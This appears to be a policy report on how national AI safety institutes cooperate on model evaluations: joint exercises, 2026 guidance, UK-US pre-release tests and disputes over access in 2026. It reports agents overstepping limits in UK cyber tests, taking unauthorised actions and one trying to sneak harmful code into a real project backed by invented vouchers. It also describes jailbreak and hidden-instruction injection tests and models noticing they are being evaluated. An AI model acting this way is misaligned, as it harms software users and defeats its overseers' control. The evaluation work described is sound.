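At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator as "helping shape efforts" towards rigorous measurement, and quotes the UK institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, on supporting partners. This description gives the coordinator no power to assign work, settle technical disputes or press members that fail to deliver. Neither the mission statement nor the announcement of the new role mentions a secretariat, a common budget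 or a binding work plan, and as of early October 2026 there is no public record of any. Joint work therefore depends on which institutes have staff to spare, and those have mostly been Singapore's and the UK's.

### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, technical staff from the US, the UK and Singapore met weekly to test Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. GSM8K covers school mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 covers reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and MMMLU covers ability in fourteen languages.

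For the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that staff exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

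This is the clearest case of replication in the Network's record. The members knew that the test was probably too easy to distinguish good models, so a third score added little information about Llama. But comparing results exposed an error of 6.3 percentage points in Singapore's measurement, which Singapore could easily have published if it had worked alone. The check worked because each team had its own set-up and showed the others its logs. If they had exchanged only final scores, they would have known that they disagreed but not why. The US and UK results still don't fully agree, since their margins of error do not overlap.

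For the reading comprehension test, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3%. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5%. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7%. Because the US changed both the reasoning and the instructions, it is unclear from these figures which change helped.

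The reading test was more an experiment in prompting than a replication. An official comparing two governments' scores for the same model could see a nine-point difference that reflects only how hard each government worked on its prompts. The teams concluded that institutes should agree on methods and register their plans before testing, and should report the range of scores that different prompts produce.

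Only the US ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the US gave it worked examples in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The Network had many native speakers who could help with this problem.

### Ten languages, one set of runs

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and every member except the US took part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute introduced it on 10 February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*.

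The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two downloadable models, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The full set had 699 prompts, but some languages received only part of it. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts in total. Singapore then ran both models in every language, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Staff at the institutes judged the same answers, with each institute taking one to three languages.

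On average, human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Surprisingly, both models' privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some other languages.

The automatic judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the judge marked as acceptable. Marking the answers a second time was worthwhile, because an institute that relied on this judge in Japanese would have mismarked nearly one answer in five, assuming the humans were right. The human markers were sometimes unsure, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt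 again.

Repeating the model runs added less. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. Their runs could reveal a fault in Singapore's installation but not in the questions, and the jailbreaking questions may have had one. A model normally receives the developer's instructions separately from the user's message, but the testers had combined them. Combining them makes an attack harder to distinguish from a legitimate instruction, which may partly explain why jailbreaking protection looked weak in so many languages. More markers could not have corrected for this because they were all reading answers to the same prompts.

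Dividing the work by language also drew on knowledge that a central team would probably have lacked. Canadian staff, who handled Cantonese, noticed that some prompts were no longer harmful under Canadian law, for example because copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there in 2016. They advised the Network to consider local law and culture when choosing prompts for the next exercise.

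At least one outside body has used the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. The Forum is a good audience because its members can change their models. But the brief appeared about a year and a half after the first write-up, and the scores describe models that are now old. The finding about automatic judges has probably held up better, at least as a reason to check newer judges.

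### Testing agents

The Network published its third exercise, on AI agents, on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the members' largest test to date. The US again did not take part, although the other members used the US centre's version of a cybersecurity benchmark. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Japan as a third leader.

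In Singapore's strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools instead of real websites and bank accounts. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but ambiguous, so a careful agent would ask for clarification first. Two models judged the results this time. Singapore kept their verdicts off the human markers' main sheets after complaints about the previous round.

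The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%, both well below the chat models' scores in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents present greater safety challenges. They may be right, but the pass rates are poor evidence for this because they don't separate unsafe behaviour from incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task just because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English broke down during execution.

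The Canadian staff who marked the Farsi results found that agents followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because they used the tools too poorly to carry them out. The staff expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Several institutes did extra work on this strand, and it was not all of the same value:

- Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English answers. This was replication, and it was needed, since the two automatic judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the judge and the language.
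- France tried another model and a simpler set of instructions for the judge, which extended the test without repeating it.
- South Korea varied the model's size and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Temperature made no significant difference, and larger models generally did better.

The main results still come from a single run for each model and language. The shared figures are also not entirely consistent. The Canadian contribution gives the better agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French contribution gives 60%. The institutes may have differed in how they treated answers that nobody could assess.

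The cybersecurity strand had a better design. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at a puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The three institutes first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. This design gives much of the benefit of replication without requiring all three institutes to run every experiment.

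Most settings had little effect, and the choice of benchmark had the largest. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so attempts six to ten were close to duplication by the definitions used in this report. Seah and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for stronger models. The Network's later guidance refers readers to work by the UK institute that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets.

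Reading transcripts revealed problems that further runs alone would not have explained. The instructions for one puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. If three institutes download the same faulty puzzle, their matching wrong results will look like confirmation.

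The write-up also contains an error that contributors from nine members apparently missed. Its statistical analysis found that higher temperatures made Model E less successful and did not affect Model F, but its list of key findings swaps the two models.

As of early October 2026, there is no public record of a fourth joint exercise. The table compares the three.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
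|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK and, by Australia's account, Japan |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for cyber |
| Models | One | Two, plus one judge | Two agents and two judges; two others for cyber |
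| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts in ten languages | 156 tasks in nine languages; 119 cyber puzzles |
| Repeated runs | Same mathematics test by three institutes | One main run per language, with some consistency checks | One main run per language; ten attempts per cyber puzzle |
| Most useful lesson | Compare logs as well as scores | Check automatic judges against people | Check that the tasks and tools work |

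### The specialities that emerged

Through the exercises, members came to divide the work loosely by speciality, which the founding text had not specified. Singapore became the main organiser of multilingual tests, using its own software, Moonshot. The UK took on cybersecurity and statistical analysis, using its software, Inspect. Among the other contributors, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and Canada supplied speakers of Farsi and Cantonese.

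Members seem to volunteer for the joint exercises they prefer to lead, which works well for the topics they choose. No member led one on biological or chemical weapons, although the G7's code for developers includes testing for these risks. In the published record, the Network has cooperated most on the risks that are easiest to discuss in public. The institutes may be working on weapons risks privately, and some governments could be sharing tests without any public record. UK AISI summarises Canadian advice that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as datasets on these weapons.

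The US led the pilot and has not been listed as a participant since, but it has greatly influenced the Network's written guidance.

### The guidance of 2026

The members held workshops with researchers and companies in San Diego and published the results in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents them as a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers. The UK AI Security Institute posted its own version as a summary of the discussions.

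Members then divided some of the open questions among themselves. Singapore wrote about testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model. Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to do first when money and time are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as a fourth contributor to the series. Having one author for each question makes sense, because a second essay on disclosure would probably add less than a first essay on another question.

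The longer document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July, around the time of the Network's meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Much of its advice would have prevented problems in the joint exercises.

Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs well. If they then report the score on the same questions, it will tend to be too high because they have partly fitted the prompts to those questions. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported score. The evaluator should not look at the last set until tuning is finished.

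Reporting a score on only part of a benchmark makes it less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the evaluator keeps 25 for the reported score. If the model gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or plus or minus 20 percentage points. By comparison, three governments looked for bugs in 2024 because of a gap of only 6.5 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark may need to find more questions.

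A second practice is to separate how a model produces answers from how the evaluator marks them. Evaluators should mark every model they compare in the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this rule, the UK and US scores on the reading test in 2024 could both be right, as measures of different things about Llama.

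The Network also asks evaluators to check automatic judges against human markers on a representative sample, because the Japanese results had shown the need for this. It asks them to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and all settings. The three teams in the pilot used these records to find out why they disagreed.

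Members have not agreed whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. The small organisations that the guidance is meant to help will need answers to both questions. There is also no accepted way to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if it doesn't say so. Evaluators should report any remark about being tested in a model's reasoning, but a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed. Singapore's strand of the agent exercise found at least seven of these remarks in English alone, including one from an agent that produced a fake identity while recommending that people use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

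Much of the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft US guidance, and nearly every part refers readers to it for more detail. The document partly repeats that guidance, though the Network has added more specific advice on getting the best performance out of a model. The repetition may still be useful, because an evaluator in Nairobi or Seoul may be more willing to adopt a method endorsed by ten members than one endorsed by the US alone. But the members' agreement should not count as ten independent judgements that the American method is right.

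The document leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and most of the problems specific to agents. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the 2024 mission statement gave this as its example of the guidance the Network would provide.

### A name without "safety"

At its San Diego meeting, the Network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The official reason was that members wanted to concentrate on the science of testing. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* broadly follows this explanation and describes a move towards rigorous and comparable methods.

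Good arguments support the narrower task. The G7 already had a code of conduct for developers, and a second set of principles from the institutes would have added work for companies and probably some contradictions. The existing political forums would not have investigated why Singapore's software misread Llama's answers. A technical body can also be useful to several forums at once. For example, Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the Network's work with the UN's scientific panel on AI to help define what to measure and how.

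Other people mainly noticed that the word "safety" was gone, and the trade news service MLex put this in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government's announcement uses "safety" only when giving the old name, and both the minister's remarks and the surrounding text emphasise trust, adoption and economic benefits. The US government had already removed the word from its own institute's name. It later removed it from the name of NIST's industry consortium, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as part of a "trend away from safety". The Network's new name suited that policy and may have made it easier for the US to stay in the Network.

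The record before the renaming supports the more generous reading. Members had said since the pilot that they were studying methods and that the scores were secondary, so the new name describes fairly well what they were already doing. But the subject of the work has also changed. In 2025 the institutes jointly tested whether models refused to help with crimes and whether agents leaked private data. In 2026 they published guidance that is largely about measuring capabilities and leaves safeguards to publications that may come later.

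The retreat is therefore modest so far, and it could be temporary. UK AISI reports that the members will next work on further best practices, particularly for testing what agents can do. If they also agree on how to test whether agents refuse harmful tasks, they will resume the work that Singapore led in 2025, with better methods.

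## Two institutes testing the same model

The Network's joint testing exercises used models that anyone could download. In late 2024, the UK institute and the US centre, then still called an AI safety institute, tested two models that their developers had not yet released. The full Network has never done this in public.

### The agreement of April 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

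The word "contracts" matters because an institute sees an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer. If that agreement forbids the institute to share what it learns, the memorandum doesn't override it. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also lists shared access to models as an aim, which the government's summary leaves out. Neither government could have promised this access on its own, because the models belong to companies.

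### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic gave both institutes early access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1, released on 5 December. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they ran independent tests, worked together on methods and interpretation, and gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. The results became public on 19 November, four weeks after Sonnet's release.

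Both institutes tested the models' skill at hacking and at software and AI development, and both tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. They did not divide the areas of risk by country, but they did use different tasks. The US centre relied on public benchmarks, while the UK institute mixed public tasks with private ones. The table combines the results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Figures in brackets are for the best older model that the institute tested for comparison.

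| Model and area | US result | UK result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, biology | Mostly well below human experts; sometimes above them when it had software tools | Not published |
| Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% of 40 challenges (35%) | 36% of "apprentice" challenges (29%) |
| Sonnet, software and AI development | 57% of the best human improvement to a model (48%) | 66% of software tasks (64%); 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
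| Sonnet, safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |
| o1, biology | Similar to older models; better with software tools | Not published |
| o1, cyber | 45% of 40 challenges (35%) | 36% of "apprentice" challenges (46%) |
| o1, software and AI development | 48% of the best human improvement to a model (49%) | 50% of software tasks (67%); 57% of reasoning tasks (58%) |

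Neither institute's cyber result is evidence of a real difference between Sonnet and an older model. The US centre found Sonnet slightly worse, by one challenge out of 40, and the UK institute found it slightly better, by one out of 14. With so few tasks, the standard error on the UK's 36% is about 13 percentage points.

The disagreement about o1 is larger. The US centre found it well ahead of the older models, while the UK institute found it behind them. The likely cause is cryptography, which accounts for 15 of the 40 challenges in the US set. Three of these were solved only by o1, and without them it would have led the best older model by one challenge. The institutes concluded that o1 was roughly level with the older models except in cryptography, which is a fair reading of both sets of results. An official who had seen only the US results could have concluded that o1 was better at hacking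 in general.

The two teams' findings agreed most clearly on safeguards. Both teams got Sonnet to answer requests it should have refused, using partly different attacks. This is a useful replication because the second team could easily have failed.

In the other areas the two efforts mostly complemented each other. The UK institute found that Sonnet did slightly worse on private challenges than on public ones, which could mean some of the public ones were in its training data. The US centre couldn't have noticed this, since all its cyber challenges were public. UK staff also gave Sonnet hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. On one target Sonnet consistently found two of three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, even with hints.

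When three institutes gave Llama the same mathematics test, a gap in their scores led them to a fault in Singapore's software. If institutes use different tasks, however, a gap between their scores doesn't alert them to such faults. The o1 results may be an example. In November the US centre scored the upgraded Sonnet at 57% on improving AI models. In December the upgraded Sonnet was one of the comparison models for o1, yet the best comparison model scored only 49%. The US centre may have left Sonnet out of that part of the test or changed the software around the models, but NIST's summary gives no reason for the lower score. If the UK institute had run the same benchmark, someone would probably have had to explain the difference.

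The institutes made no claim about whether either model was safe to release. They called their findings preliminary and blamed the short period of access for some of the gaps. The developers did little to publicise the results. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the findings.

### A Chinese model in 2026

On 23 July 2026, the two institutes published another joint assessment, this time of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot had put the model online a week earlier, so this was not a pre-deployment test in the usual sense. The company planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July.

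The institutes used two cyber tests:

- ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model at hacking. It never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41.
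- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms, so a real company with decent security should be harder to attack. Still, one complete success in ten attempts is worrying for a model that anyone can download.

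The institutes had uneven access to the models. They ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so the developers evidently cooperated.

The institutes published one set of scores for Kimi K3 under both names. An outsider can't tell which institute ran which test, whether both ran any of them, or whether they ever disagreed. In 2024 readers could compare the American and British results. Some of the Kimi K3 tests may have been replicated, but it is safer to treat the assessment as pooled work. In late 2025 the US centre tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, alone. NIST reported then that the model was the most capable Chinese one but behind the leading American ones. The two institutes' joint conclusion in 2026 was much the same.

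As of mid-October 2026, there is no public comparison of UK and US results for a closed American model released in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, describes an Anthropic model announced in April as a step up over earlier frontier models. The institute's blog also covers tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The US centre may have tested the same models and kept the results inside government. Officials in both countries may therefore know whether their findings agree, but people outside government do not.

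The joint work of 2026 concerns a Chinese model, probably because neither government had a domestic company to protect and both had reason to tell the public how far behind the model was. Once anyone can download a model, its developer and home government can't stop a foreign institute from testing it.

### What early access is for

The developer of a closed model decides who may test it, when and how deeply. An outside tester who has only the public version must test it with the company's safeguards in place, and may never find out what the model can do without them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how much more a developer can offer. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, unpublished configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried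 to get past early safeguards, and the company changed its defences in response.

A test after release can still uncover the same weakness, but by then thousands of people may be able to exploit it. A second opinion is most useful before launch, when a developer can fix a problem most easily.

Most leading developers are American, which limits how governments can divide the work. A country might have excellent biologists and be willing to do all the testing for biological weapons risks, but it can't test a model it can't access. It can still translate prompts, write tasks or test downloadable models, as several members of the Network do. Closed frontier models can be tested only by countries whose institutes the developers and the US government are willing to admit.

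### June 2026

That willingness could change quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model* reports that officials had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards against misuse. The ban applied to non-Americans inside the United States as well as abroad, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Anthropic said it could not reliably enforce a rule based on nationality, and it suspended both models for all customers.

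G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said on the way there that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Financial Express reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, accepted that such models could pose security risks but criticised the restriction. On 17 June the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the US access to advanced American models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* says the scheme is meant to help partners build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

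The scheme therefore mainly covered using the models rather than testing them. An institute testing a model may need a version without safeguards weeks before the launch, while a bank looking for security flaws in its own software can use the finished product. If the G7 had adopted the scheme as reported, a country could have become a trusted customer while its institute still had no early access.

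As of mid-October 2026, no public record shows that the G7 set up the scheme, agreed on who would qualify or appointed anyone to run it. Instead, the US government eased the restriction in stages. On 26 June it allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 again. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, states that the models were off the global market for several weeks. By September the newer Fable 5.1 was generally available.

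Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, remained mostly limited to selected American organisations. Ticong reports that the UK institute could still test Mythos 5, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in September. In effect, some foreign partners gained access one at a time and without published criteria.

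### America first in the queue

The exceptions did not extend to the next model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times. Comparable American organisations got access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had let no organisation outside the US see the model.

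A second case followed on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

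Anthropic has not explained its decision on Mythos 5.1, but at least two reasons are plausible. Some British officials suspected a request from Washington, though Minval Politika notes that nobody had confirmed this. Another possible reason is an accident during the UK institute's cyber tests, which gave AI agents internet access and removed the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some of its external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

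Safety worries about one institute are at best part of the reason Anthropic shut out every organisation outside the US. Such worries could reasonably make a developer hesitate to give the same testers a stronger model a few weeks later, but they would not explain why it excluded the other organisations. The Politico report, if accurate, explains the wider exclusion better.

The harm from the American policy depends on whether it makes other institutes test after American officials or bars them from testing before release. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is consistent with a rule that American officials go first. Such a rule would do limited harm if developers left time for the second test. But if the American test finishes on the eve of the launch, the foreign institute gets the model at about the same time as the public. In the calculation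 at the start, adding a second tester raised the chance of finding a flaw from 60% to 84%. Governments lose that gain before release if only one institute can test the model, however good its staff are.

Officials in London also fear that only the United States will review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The US administration has not published its security framework for AI, so an ally that relied on American reviews would not know what they covered. The Financial Times reports that the British government has ordered an assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

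### What Canada and the UK renewed

On 13 October 2026, three weeks after the Politico report, Canada and the UK renewed the May 2024 partnership between their institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) contains the renewed terms, and the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) contains the original ones.

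| Subject | Partnership of 2024 | Renewal of 2026 | Does the Network cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A new secondments initiative | "Exploring" exchanges | Not one of its four areas |
| Methods | Joint research on "systemic AI safety" | Regular exchanges on evaluation methods and good practice | Yes, with published guidance |
| Joint tests | Not among the headline items | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations | Yes, three exercises so far |
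| Computing power | Shared priority access to a new British resource | Not mentioned | No |
| Sensitive information | Not among the headline items | Sharing through Five Eyes channels where appropriate | No duty to share |
| Standards | Not among the headline items | Work on interoperable AI security standards | In part, through its guidance |

The new wording on staff is weaker than the old. Ministers announced a secondments initiative in 2024, and more than two years later the partners are "exploring staff exchanges". Either the first initiative produced little or the governments want to start again. The new text no longer mentions computing power, possibly because the two countries signed a separate memorandum on it in January 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*).

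The work on methods most obviously repeats the Network's, because the Canadian and UK institutes already discuss evaluation practice there with eight other members. A two-way exchange could go into more detail, but the same specialists will probably attend both meetings. Coordinated tests would also overlap with the Network's exercises unless the two institutes chose models or risks that the larger group can't handle.

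The Network has no equivalent to the arrangement for sensitive information. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, whose intelligence agencies have long shared secrets. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so a report on how a model might help someone attack a power station could go to Canada through that channel, but not to France, Japan or Kenya. Neither Canada nor the UK has promised the other access to any unreleased model. The UK institute could share what it learns from an American developer only if its contract with that developer allows it.

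### The case for working in pairs

Two institutes can work faster than ten. The UK institute and the US centre published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after the model came out and before its planned release for download, when the results were most useful to anyone preparing for that release. The Network's exercises took months. The comparison is a little unfair because those exercises were meant to improve methods, but ten members seem unlikely to approve a joint statement on a Chinese model within a week.

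Secrecy is a stronger argument for bilateral testing. The UK institute withheld its biology results in both tests of 2024, and the US centre had help on o1 from the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. Governments won't discuss such work freely in a group of ten members, some of which have no intelligence-sharing agreement with each other. With only two institutes involved, developers also have to trust fewer people with details of their safeguards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) calls bilateral agreements the "responsive layer" of AI safety governance, referring to this combination of small numbers and speed.

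Keeping test results secret mainly harms people outside the channel through which they are shared. Kenya has little prospect of joining a Five Eyes channel, though its people will use the same models. Hospitals and banks can't use secret results to decide whether to rely on a model, and other researchers can't correct errors in those results.

Parallel channels also multiply quickly. The Network's ten members would need 45 agreements for every pair to have its own. They have far fewer, but the UK AI Security Institute alone has announced partnerships with bodies or governments in France, the US, Canada, Australia and Germany, and the UK also has one with Singapore. The Australian agreement of May 2026 covers good practice in evaluation and sharing research findings, which is almost exactly what the Network does. The German agreement is easier to justify because Germany has no seat of its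 own in the Network.

The events of September 2026 count against the trust argument in particular. The UK-US agreement is the most developed of these partnerships, but it did not secure the UK institute a place in testing Mythos 5.1. A memorandum between two institutes binds neither the developers nor the White House. It makes cooperation easy while everyone wants it, but a government that needs a guarantee would have to get one from the companies' contracts or from American policy.

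Pairs of institutes therefore seem the right size for testing closed models and handling dangerous findings, but a poor setting for agreeing on methods, which can be shared even when the results can't. In the 2024 Sonnet test, for example, the US centre adapted the Cybench hacking challenges to run on the UK institute's software and repaired several faulty tasks.

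## Japan's work in both the Hiroshima process and the institutes

Japan proposed the Hiroshima process and was the third country to open a safety institute, after the UK and the US. Its government therefore works on both what developers should report and how institutes should test developers' models. Japan should be at least as able as any other government to keep the two efforts consistent.

### Which ministry does what

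The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications leads Japan's work on the Hiroshima process. It organises the Friends Group and the Partners' Community, and its minister represented Japan when G7 digital ministers discussed frontier models in October 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs helps with the diplomacy. Its *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）* (2026) summarises an April 2026 agreement with France to promote AI governance in line with the Hiroshima process and to cooperate more on the safety and security risks of AI models.

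The secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists twelve ministries and agencies that take part in its work, along with five public research and technology bodies. The communications ministry is one of the twelve, so it can influence the institute, but it does not supervise it.

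The ministries consult each other in two committees. The Cabinet Office runs a liaison council that sets government policy on AI safety. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee, where section heads from the ministries review the institute's plans. Suguru Nishimura, one of the institute's deputy directors, came from the communications ministry, where he once handled OECD matters, according to Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). The institute attended the first Friends Group meeting in February 2025.

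In practice, coordination seems weaker than this structure suggests. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, records a complaint from the consultations behind it that Japan has no forum for deciding its position on international cooperation. The complaint is anonymous and may reflect one person's view, but the plan offers little in response beyond noting that the institute will consult the ministries concerned. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) had already made a related complaint, calling the institute's governance "multi-layered" and blaming the many agencies involved for a lack of agility. There is no public record of the liaison council discussing how the OECD reports might inform the institute's tests.

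### An institute that mostly writes guides

The government has given the institute three tasks: to support policy with research on evaluation methods and standards, to collect and share knowledge within Japan, and to work with foreign institutes. It is not a regulator and has no power to demand access to a model, approve a release or punish a developer. The Cabinet Office's plan defines its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

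Japan's institute is also small. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, some of them shared with other bodies, and reported a supplementary budget of ¥380 million for fiscal 2024. Using 2024 figures, it put the UK institute at over 200 staff with £100 million in initial funding, and the US centre at about 30 staff with $10 million. It concluded that Japan was far behind both countries in staff and funding. Its figures support this for the UK, but they show a gap with the US only in funding.

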